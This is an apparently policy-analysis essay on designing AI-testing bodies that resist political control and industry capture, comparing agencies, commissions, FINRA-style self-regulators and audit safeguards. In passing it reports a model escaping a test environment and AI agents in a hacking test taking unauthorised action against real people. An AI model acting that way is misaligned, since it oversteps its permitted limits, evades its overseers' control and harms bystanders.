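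But every model assessment NIST lists since the June order is of a Chinese model. The two evaluations Budd cited from before the halt were also of Chinese models, so the public may have lost less than the word "halt" suggests. Even before the halt, the centre had published much more about the faults of DeepSeek's models than about those of the American models it tests by agreement.

Fall resigned on 20 July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. A department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). That may be true, but officials also expected to name a successor within weeks, and the centre still had no permanent head on 8 November. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been running both organisations. Meanwhile, the White House set up "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse that coordinates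 security reviews and manages access to some advanced models. The centre was not listed as a participant, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Department about the centre on 13 August. Khanna (2026) noted that a model the American and British institutes had evaluated escaped from a test environment that month.

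On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, at about the time Burns lost the post. A White House official said the centre's leadership needed to be closer to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Kratsios, who had wanted NIST to leave safety evaluation alone, would help supervise the government's main safety evaluators.

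Two former officials said people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to a November Associated Press report published by ABC News. Critics feared the administration might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

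The coordination argument is credible. According to Transformer, Politico named seven officials who took part in discussions when the White House first responded to Anthropic's Mythos model, and none of them worked at the centre. Fall joined technical meetings with Anthropic only the following Monday. Involving testers earlier would probably have helped, but they can brief the White House every day without giving it control over their reports. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered one of the centre's findings, though outsiders would struggle to detect a change to a secret report.

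### The deleted ban on interference

On 19 August the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy, which applies to all its agencies and so presumably to the testing centre. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) compared the new text with the January 2025 version, adopted just before Trump took office. The old policy promised that scientific findings "are not suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes" and forbade interference in data collection and analysis without scientific justification. The new policy drops both passages and no longer calls protection from inappropriate influence a hallmark of scientific integrity.

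The department didn't announce the change or respond to NPR's questions about it. The change probably had to do with a Census Bureau report on voting by non-citizens, not with AI. The bureau, another Commerce agency, had published the report a day earlier, and it came from a team with ties to a think tank that former Trump officials founded. Robert Santos, a former director of the bureau, thought the department might have revised the policy to match what it had just done.

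The old ban was in force in June, but it didn't stop officials from telling the testing centre to pause publishing. Officials could say that they were delaying reports for security, which the policy didn't forbid. The ban did at least let a scientist whose manager wanted a finding changed point to a written rule and file a complaint. The revised policy also sets up a new system for investigating alleged violations, in which the department's lawyers have a smaller role. A separate federal regulation requires impartial data from statistical agencies such as the Census Bureau, but it doesn't cover the testing centre, which is not a statistical agency.

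### When politics and capture combine

Political control can make oversight bodies easier to capture. A company that wants a more lenient finding from independent testers has to persuade people who can check its claims. If a few politicians can overrule the testers, the company can focus on persuading those politicians instead.

The export restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 show how this could happen. The centre seems to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic withdrew it, but Transformer found that the results had little influence. Transformer describes a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. They may have been right, but their decision would have been easier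 to defend if they had based it on a technical finding that others could examine.

Political neglect can also leave a government dependent on the companies it oversees. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's cuts to agencies and its susceptibility to outside interests undermine trust in its oversight of AI. In September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, without saying how the government would monitor it. He announced a "Super Intelligence Force" shortly after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The testing centre had no permanent head to argue on its behalf.

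But companies sometimes want a stronger overseer. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer benefits from official tests if customers believe the results, and customers have less reason to believe them if politicians decide which results to publish. Anthropic's experience also shows other companies that a government with tight control over testing can use that control against them.

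### The Supreme Court's removal ruling

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from presidents by putting several commissioners in charge and allowing the president to dismiss them only for good cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that Congress could not limit dismissals this way at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had fired one of its commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The court had upheld the same protection in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

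In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) exercises it by issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies. Dozens of other agencies have similar protections against removal, which now look legally weak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The court treated the Federal Reserve differently. In a narrow ruling the same day, it found that the administration had not given one of the bank's governors a proper chance to argue her case before dismissing her (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). In her dissent, Justice Sonia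 Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

No statute protects the head of the testing centre from removal, so the White House did not need this ruling to remove Burns. The ruling matters more for any stronger body Congress might create. The court said an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". An AI commission that could block a release would clearly exercise such power, and one that could compel a company to hand over a model probably would too. The leaders of a body that only tested models by agreement and published the results might still qualify for protection, because the court left open whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving an AI overseer power over companies and protecting its leaders from removal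 by the president.

It still has other ways to limit a president's influence:

- It can require the Senate to confirm an agency's leaders.
- It can prescribe the procedures an agency must follow. A law could, for example, set a deadline for publishing test results, with secrets removed.
- It can forbid a commission to act unless enough members are present, or unless a large majority agrees. A large majority would usually have to include someone from the opposition party.
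- It can take back an agency's powers or divide them among other agencies, though Justice Neil Gorsuch expects that a president would veto this.

Quorum and supermajority rules make it harder for an agency to act, which is useful when people fear its actions. They could be harmful in AI testing, where a government may want the agency to do less. A president who disliked the tests could leave seats empty until the commission had too few members to act.

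The court also didn't decide whether a president can directly dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint, or how far Congress can still protect ordinary civil servants. These questions may matter more for AI testing than the dismissal of commissioners, because mostly lower-ranking staff run the tests and write the reports.

### The democratic case for political direction

Roberts argued that presidential control makes officials answerable to the public, because they answer to the president and the president answers to voters. If no elected politician can dismiss an official, voters have no way to correct that official's mistakes. He also doubted that independence produces neutral experts, because he thought agencies that escape the president's control often become more dependent on Congress instead.

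There is a serious argument for political control of oversight bodies. Whether Heron's benefits justify the extra crime is a question of values, and 30 testers have no better claim to answer it than anyone else. An elected president is entitled to give a testing centre new priorities, including ones its staff dislike. Somebody also has to restrain a body that exaggerates dangers to win a larger budget.

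The argument is much stronger for political control of priorities and decisions than for political control of findings. Voters can't fairly blame or credit a president for allowing Heron's release unless they know what the testers found. A government sometimes has to keep part of this secret, but it can often publish a conclusion and withhold the method. The American centre did roughly this when it reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing cyberattacks. But anyone could already download that model, so the centre had less to keep secret than it would with an unreleased American one.

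### Political control in the EU and Britain

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, whose political leaders also negotiate trade with the United States. They could protect a trade deal by never investigating an American developer, or by keeping the office's safety unit small. They couldn't easily weaken the office's legal powers, because changing the AI Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. The law therefore does more to stop political leaders from removing the office's powers than to make them use those powers. A company that the Commission fines can appeal to the EU's courts, but a citizen would find it much harder to challenge a decision not to investigate. The Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, but that is too drastic a response to one neglected case.

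AISI has even less legal protection, because it is a directorate of the Cabinet Office with no statute of its own. Ministers have already changed its name, focus and department, and they could order it to stop publishing at any time. So far they have used their power with more restraint than the American administration. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A government intent on controlling the news would probably have withheld that information.

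AISI has been less open with Parliament. In July 2026 the House of Commons business committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the future of work. AISI didn't confirm a meeting until September, and the date it offered fell in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. In a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, the committee's chair complained that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The chair asked for a date when Parliament was sitting and copied in the AI minister.

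A busy summer may explain the delay, but the delay still shows how independence and accountability can conflict. A testing body that controls its own schedule and publications is harder for ministers to manipulate but can also be harder for MPs to question. Byrne's letter had some force because a minister oversees AISI and could tell it to cooperate. A law that freed AISI from ministers would remove that pressure unless it also required the institute to answer to Parliament. Britain already has this arrangement for its public spending auditor, who is an officer of the House of Commons and reports to MPs instead of ministers.

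## Institutional designs and safeguards against capture

Making an overseer answer to the legislature, as Britain does with its spending auditor, limits what ministers can do to it but does little to curb the influence of companies that supply its data and may hire its staff. Several designs recurred in the American debate of 2026. They differ in who pays for the overseer, who appoints its leaders, who gives it access to models, who can stop a release, and who sees the findings.

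### An agency or a commission

The simplest design is an executive agency led by a single presidential appointee. ARI wants the federal government to set binding standards for each developer's safety framework and to send examiners to check that developers follow them. OpenAI would make testing compulsory but would not let the testing centre block a release or delay one past a deadline. Executive agencies can therefore have very different powers, but all are vulnerable because Congress can hold their budgets flat and the president can dismiss their heads.

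*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes an AI regulator led by five people instead of one. Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, thinks a group deliberates better and brings in more perspectives. The commission could investigate companies, require regular reports from them, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It might have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in classified and public versions. Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license developers and whether companies should fund it.

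A company seeking a favourable decision from a five-member commission would have to persuade three commissioners, which is harder than persuading one administrator. But since the Supreme Court's ruling in June, Congress probably can't stop a president from dismissing all five. Sunstein suggests that the president could publicly promise to remove commissioners only for good cause. No court would enforce that promise, so it would protect commissioners only if the president cared about being seen to break it.

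### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American stockbrokers without being part of the government. It is a nonprofit corporation registered in Delaware, though it has the equivalent of its own judges, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Most firms that sell securities to the public must join. They fund FINRA through fees based mainly on their revenue, trading and number of staff, and taxpayers contribute nothing.

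In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) counts 12 public governors and 10 industry governors on FINRA's board. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. FINRA's staff examine firms and bring cases against those that break the rules. A firm that loses can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA, and then to a federal court. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules and can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them.

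This close supervision developed slowly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts that in 1934 Congress left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. An early SEC chairman compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Self-regulation proved inadequate in some areas, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and penalties.

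### A FINRA for AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. The leading developers would fund it, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would later be required to release a model in the United States.

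Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing such a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The story, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), notes that it was unclear who would pay for the body and what the SEC would do.

Thomas works out the details Hassabis left open. Every developer of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations would have to join the body, and a model would have to pass safety tests before its developer could deploy it, even internally. A federal agency built from the American testing centre would supervise the body. If the body failed to write a rule the agency had requested, the agency could write its own. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three.

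On a board split 12 to 10 against the industry, the industry would win whenever two public governors voted with it. Thomas would also require a majority of the industry governors to approve each new independent governor, so that the industry respects them. The companies could then turn down anyone they expected to be difficult, and after several rounds of appointments the board might consist of people they find comfortable.

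Thomas argues that such a board would be safe from the president because its members would not be government officials. This may not hold, since in 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board that oversees company auditors as part of the government for constitutional purposes, even though the law calls it a private nonprofit. The SEC appoints that board's members, whereas Thomas's board would mostly choose its own. But Thomas suggests that Congress might name the first independent governors, which would weaken the distinction.

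*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the three companies hope to launch the authority without the government by early 2027. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The reports don't describe what it could do to a company that ignored its standards.

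According to an earlier Lawfare article, legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight distinguish a supervised self-regulator from voluntary self-regulation. As currently planned, the Standards Authority would have none of these. It resembles FINRA mainly in that the industry would run it.

### The argument over self-regulation

Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects to leaving oversight to the industry. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), he stresses that developers' decisions need to serve the public interest. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (October 2026), he criticizes the president's accord with the companies for letting them define the scope of their own oversight. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026), an article for the Roosevelt Institute,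 accepts a narrow role for self-regulators but not as a substitute for public oversight.

Supporters reply that a self-regulator would be faster and more skilled than an agency. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI changes faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. A private body could also pay more than government scales allow, and Thomas expects good engineers to cost about $1 million a year each. On capture, *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that a self-regulator would replace this with a formal public process.

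Speed is a weaker argument for self-regulation than it sounds. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide on a self-regulator's proposed rule and can extend this to 240 days, while Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks this autumn. A self-regulator could update its tests without waiting for approval, but so could an agency if Congress let it. Blocking a model would probably be slow too. In a preliminary ruling, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't use its fast procedure to expel a firm until the SEC has reviewed the case. The Cato Institute argues that loose supervision leaves private people exercising public power, while tight supervision brings back the delays self-regulation was meant to avoid.

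The argument about skill is stronger. At Thomas's figure of $1 million each, the 72 testers in the earlier workload example would cost $72 million a year, which the developers could easily afford and Congress would be unlikely to approve. But Britain's AISI has attracted strong people for a fifth of that salary. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency the same freedoms but doubts that it would. Congress has already given bank regulators some of them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is funded by fees from the banks it supervises and sets its own pay scale, though all its salaries are below $1 million.

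The claim about lobbying seems too hopeful. Companies with seats on the new board would still lobby Congress and the supervising agency, and they would also gain a formal say in the rules.

### A standards board, and public research centres

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, proposes keeping both the industry and the president out of writing standards. An independent board would write them, and private auditors would check whether each developer had followed them. The idea comes from accounting. In 1973 the profession set up a committee in London to write international standards, which operated like a club for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 its members became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and began to draw salaries from a foundation they didn't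 control. Since 2009 public regulators have been able to veto appointments to the accounting board, but not its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

Governments could follow the SEC's example and refuse to recognise the Standards Authority's standards until it cuts its ties to the companies. They would have to act much sooner, however, because the accountants took 28 years.

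Accounting also shows the design's weak point, which is that even an excellent standard written by an independent board can depend on auditors who want to keep the client. American companies had detailed standards and outside auditors long before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million the year before, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

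The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres assess models for the classified hacking benchmark in the June executive order. The Defense Department would appoint centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, which keeps the extra cost and delay manageable.

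The centres would be less independent of the government. The National Security Agency, whose judgement they are supposed to check, is part of the department that would appoint them. One of the centres on the federation's list, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, works for the agency. The centres could catch an honest technical mistake, but they would offer less protection if the department's leaders wanted a particular answer.

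| Design | Who pays | Who appoints its leaders | Who grants access | Who can stop a release | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | Congress | The president | Congress, by law | Depends on the law; nobody in OpenAI's plan | The public, in OpenAI's plan |
| Commission (Sunstein) | Congress, or companies if a law requires it | Normally the president and Senate | The commission, through its power to investigate | The commission, in an emergency | Perhaps the public, with a separate classified version |
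| Supervised self-regulator (Thomas) | Users of computing power, through a levy | Developers elect some governors; the board chooses the rest | Rules that bind every member | The self-regulator before release, the supervising agency afterwards | Not settled |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not announced | Apparently the companies | The companies | Not announced | Not announced |
| Standards board with auditors (Gadinis) | A foundation pays the board; in accounting, clients pay the auditors | In accounting, the foundation, with a veto for regulators | The companies, unless a law requires it | Nobody, unless a law says so | In accounting, investors see the auditor's opinion |
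| Research centres (Federation of American Scientists) | The Defense Department | The institutions that run the centres | Developers, voluntarily | Nobody | Federal agencies |

Oversight bodies that depend least on company money tend to be the most exposed to political influence, and no design avoids both problems. The Cato Institute would therefore divide the work among several specialised private evaluators. Each would answer to the agency that knows its subject, such as the health department for biology, and only a federal agency could bar a model from the market. This would suit biology and hacking, but it is less clear which agency should supervise tests for loss of control.

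### The Council on Foreign Relations plan

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy think the details of an American AI regulator matter more than its legal form. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), they raise five questions that the FINRA proposals leave open:

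- Independence: can a body judge the companies that pay for it? A public majority on the board may not be enough, because the public members' own interests can shift over time.
- National security: how will the body protect what it learns? FINRA's examinations never produce military secrets, but a body with early access to every frontier model would be a leading target for spies. If the intelligence agencies took it over, it would lose its public role. If they stayed out, dangerous abilities might go unexamined.
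- Legitimacy: why should allies accept standards from an American body that the industry pays for, or the public trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality?
- Access and talent: what happens if a company refuses to share a model, and where will the body find testers when the companies employ most of them?
- Measurement: how can it certify a model when experts haven't settled how to test one, and the model may change after the test?

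Their main answer is to separate three jobs that most proposals combine. One group, which would take no money from AI companies, would write the specifications that define what counts as "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Evaluators would use those tools to apply the specifications but would not write them.

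In Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues' podcast discussion *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (2026), Duffy argues that a public majority protects the public only if its members' interests differ from the industry's. An official from a region that depends on an industry, for example, may want what the industry wants.

The separation would stop a developer from paying the people who decide how much danger is acceptable. Companies would still have some influence, because the tools affect the results. In the Heron example, better tools more than doubled the model's success rate. If companies built the standard tools and had no reason to make them good at bringing out dangerous abilities, every evaluator could honestly report a figure that was too low. Evaluators would therefore need money to build some of their own tools. The specifications would also need funding every year, and the likely sources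 are Congress and a few foundations, which bring the problems described in earlier sections.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from a pollution study in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Each factory had to submit a yearly audit of its emissions, and it chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could strike off auditors who cheated, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost some 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

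The researchers took 473 factories around the state's two largest cities and chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
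4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent re-checkers to some factories under the old system, where auditors didn't expect them. This let them compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

| Result | Old system | New system |
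|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checkers' readings for airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, the auditors had mostly invented respectable-looking results that wouldn't attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

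Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the average fall, and limiting the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives a 28% fall for air and water pollutants combined, without separating the two.

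The number of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear, made nearly all the reductions. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed what factories did only where a serious penalty was likely.

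Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide, using software that gives auditors and officials no choice. The new guidelines also require re-checks, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State*.

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this part helped by itself. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If a factory can still choose its auditor, re-checks do little, because a reputation for leniency keeps bringing in clients. If auditors get higher pay but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money without auditing more accurately.

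A government could copy much of the Indian experiment's design for AI. A central fund could pay evaluators a fixed fee, an official could assign them to models at random, and AISI or its American counterpart could repeat a fifth of their tests. Paying evaluators fairly for accuracy would be harder, though. The Indian re-checkers could measure the same chimney with the same instrument and tell who was wrong, but two competent teams can get different results from the same AI model because one was better at drawing out its abilities. There are also far fewer AI evaluators than the 40 or so audit firms in the experiment. With only three or four, a company would soon know them all, so random assignment would offer less protection.

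### Credit ratings and Boeing

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. An agency that was too strict could lose the next deal. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies had also relied on mistaken assumptions about house prices, so the size of the failure doesn't show how much the fees contributed to it.

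Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that separate the causes better. John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied a single credit rating agency, where the monitoring team judged complex mortgage securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

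In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new security of this type, much like the Indian system. The final law replaced the board with a study, and the SEC never set one up. The companies that sell the securities still choose who rates them.

In aircraft certification, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certain Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. It later made the software more powerful, and key FAA officials did not know about that change. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A House of Representatives investigation blamed both Boeing's concealment and the FAA's excessive delegation. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did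 this approval work for the FAA perceived undue pressure.

The FAA delegated work that it lacked the staff and money to do itself. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who do the delegated work, and banned managers from interfering with them. An AI regulator delegates in a similar way whenever it accepts a developer's own test results. An agency with 25 staff has little choice, but it can decide which results are too important to delegate and repeat those tests itself.

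### Safeguards for money and jobs

Governments can add safeguards to any of these designs, and each one works against a particular kind of influence.

A levy, which is a compulsory charge at a rate fixed by law, removes a company's power over its overseer's income. When a developer and a tester negotiate a fee, the developer can offer less next time. Thomas proposes a levy on the firms that sell computing power, with upper and lower limits set by Congress. Those firms would pass the cost on to all their customers. If customers spent $200 billion a year on AI computing, a levy of 0.05% would raise $100 million, more than the $84 million that the Institute for Progress wants for the American testing centre.

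Levies can backfire when companies can choose their regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it oversaw. In 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, switched to it from a stricter agency and took its fees along. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. Companies can also gain influence when they help set the terms. The FDA negotiates its drug-review fees and targets with the industry every five years. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems later, although the agency disputed their data.

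Cooling-off periods make officials wait before they take a job with a company they have overseen, which makes a future job less valuable as a reward for leniency. American law already bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they handled, but it generally allows them to advise the company behind the scenes. A one-year ban on any work for the company would be stronger, and it would be fairer if the government paid officials while they waited. If five officials left each year, their salaries at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale would cost just under $1 million a year.

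The larger drawback of a one-year ban on working for AI companies is that it would make engineers harder to recruit. Those who join government for two years expect to return to the industry, and many would stay away if they had to spend a third year idle. A government could limit the ban to the people who set thresholds, choose which models to test or edit reports, and exempt the engineers who run the tests. Even then, an official might join a consultancy that advises the company, and the company could still hire the official after the ban ends.

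### Safeguards for findings

A duty to publish makes it harder for companies or ministers to hide a result. The law could require a short report on every model tested, by a fixed date, with secrets removed. Outsiders would then notice if a report was missing. Writing the reports takes staff time. A company that gives access voluntarily might also stop if it disliked the reports, so the duty works best alongside a legal right of access.

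Publication can also damage the tests. Tabassi warns in the discussion with Klonick and colleagues that once a benchmark decides whether a model may be released, developers soon train for it. Companies can try a published test in private and submit the model once they know it will pass. Testers can publish the results and keep some questions secret, but they then have to keep writing new ones. Officials may also write blander reports if they know every word will be public.

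Rival evaluators can protect against a single tester who has become too close to a company, but whether they do depends on who chooses between them. Suppose there are three evaluators, each with a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model and a 10% chance of failing a safe one, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule | Dangerous model passes | Safe model fails |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may try all three and needs one pass | 49% | 0.1% |
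| An official assigns one evaluator | 20% | 10% |
| All three test the model and two must pass it | 10% | 3% |
| All three test the model and all must pass it | 0.8% | 27% |

Letting developers choose among competing evaluators is worse than having only one evaluator, as roughly happened with credit ratings. Requiring a model to pass two out of three evaluations reduces both wrongful passes and wrongful failures, but costs three times as much as a single evaluation. The gain is smaller if the evaluators share tools or backgrounds, because they then make the same mistakes.

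### A public-interest group, and outside review

In the early 1990s, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* that a public-interest group should take part in dealings between a regulator and a company. The group would have the right to see all the information the regulator has, sit in on negotiations with the company, and sue the company if the regulator fails to act. A company would have to win over the group as well as the regulator. Other groups could compete for the role, so a group that became too lenient could lose it.

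For frontier AI, the group might be a consumer organisation or a trade union with a few technical staff. It could object if a regulator and a developer quietly agreed to treat Heron's seven successes as a minor problem. Including the group would mean paying salaries, arranging security clearances and negotiating more slowly. American courts generally hear only people who have suffered a concrete injury, so Congress could not simply give any group a right to sue. The group might also refuse every compromise, including sensible ones, or depend on a donor with firm views. A company willing to tell a regulator about a near miss might keep quiet if a group likely to sue it were present.

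Outside review protects against slow changes that people inside an organisation stop noticing, such as a habit of accepting a company's explanations. Reviewers with no part in the original decisions could redo the work behind a random sample of them each year. If they re-checked one in five, as in Gujarat, and an official had softened five reports, there would be about a 67% chance that the sample included at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

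Reviewers can also investigate after an accident. American air-crash investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress separated from the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's regulators. An equivalent for AI would need access to company records and secret test results, as well as another group of scarce specialists. Its reports could also make testers too cautious, because the warnings that mattered are obvious after a disaster, but nobody investigates when a nervous regulator delays a useful model.
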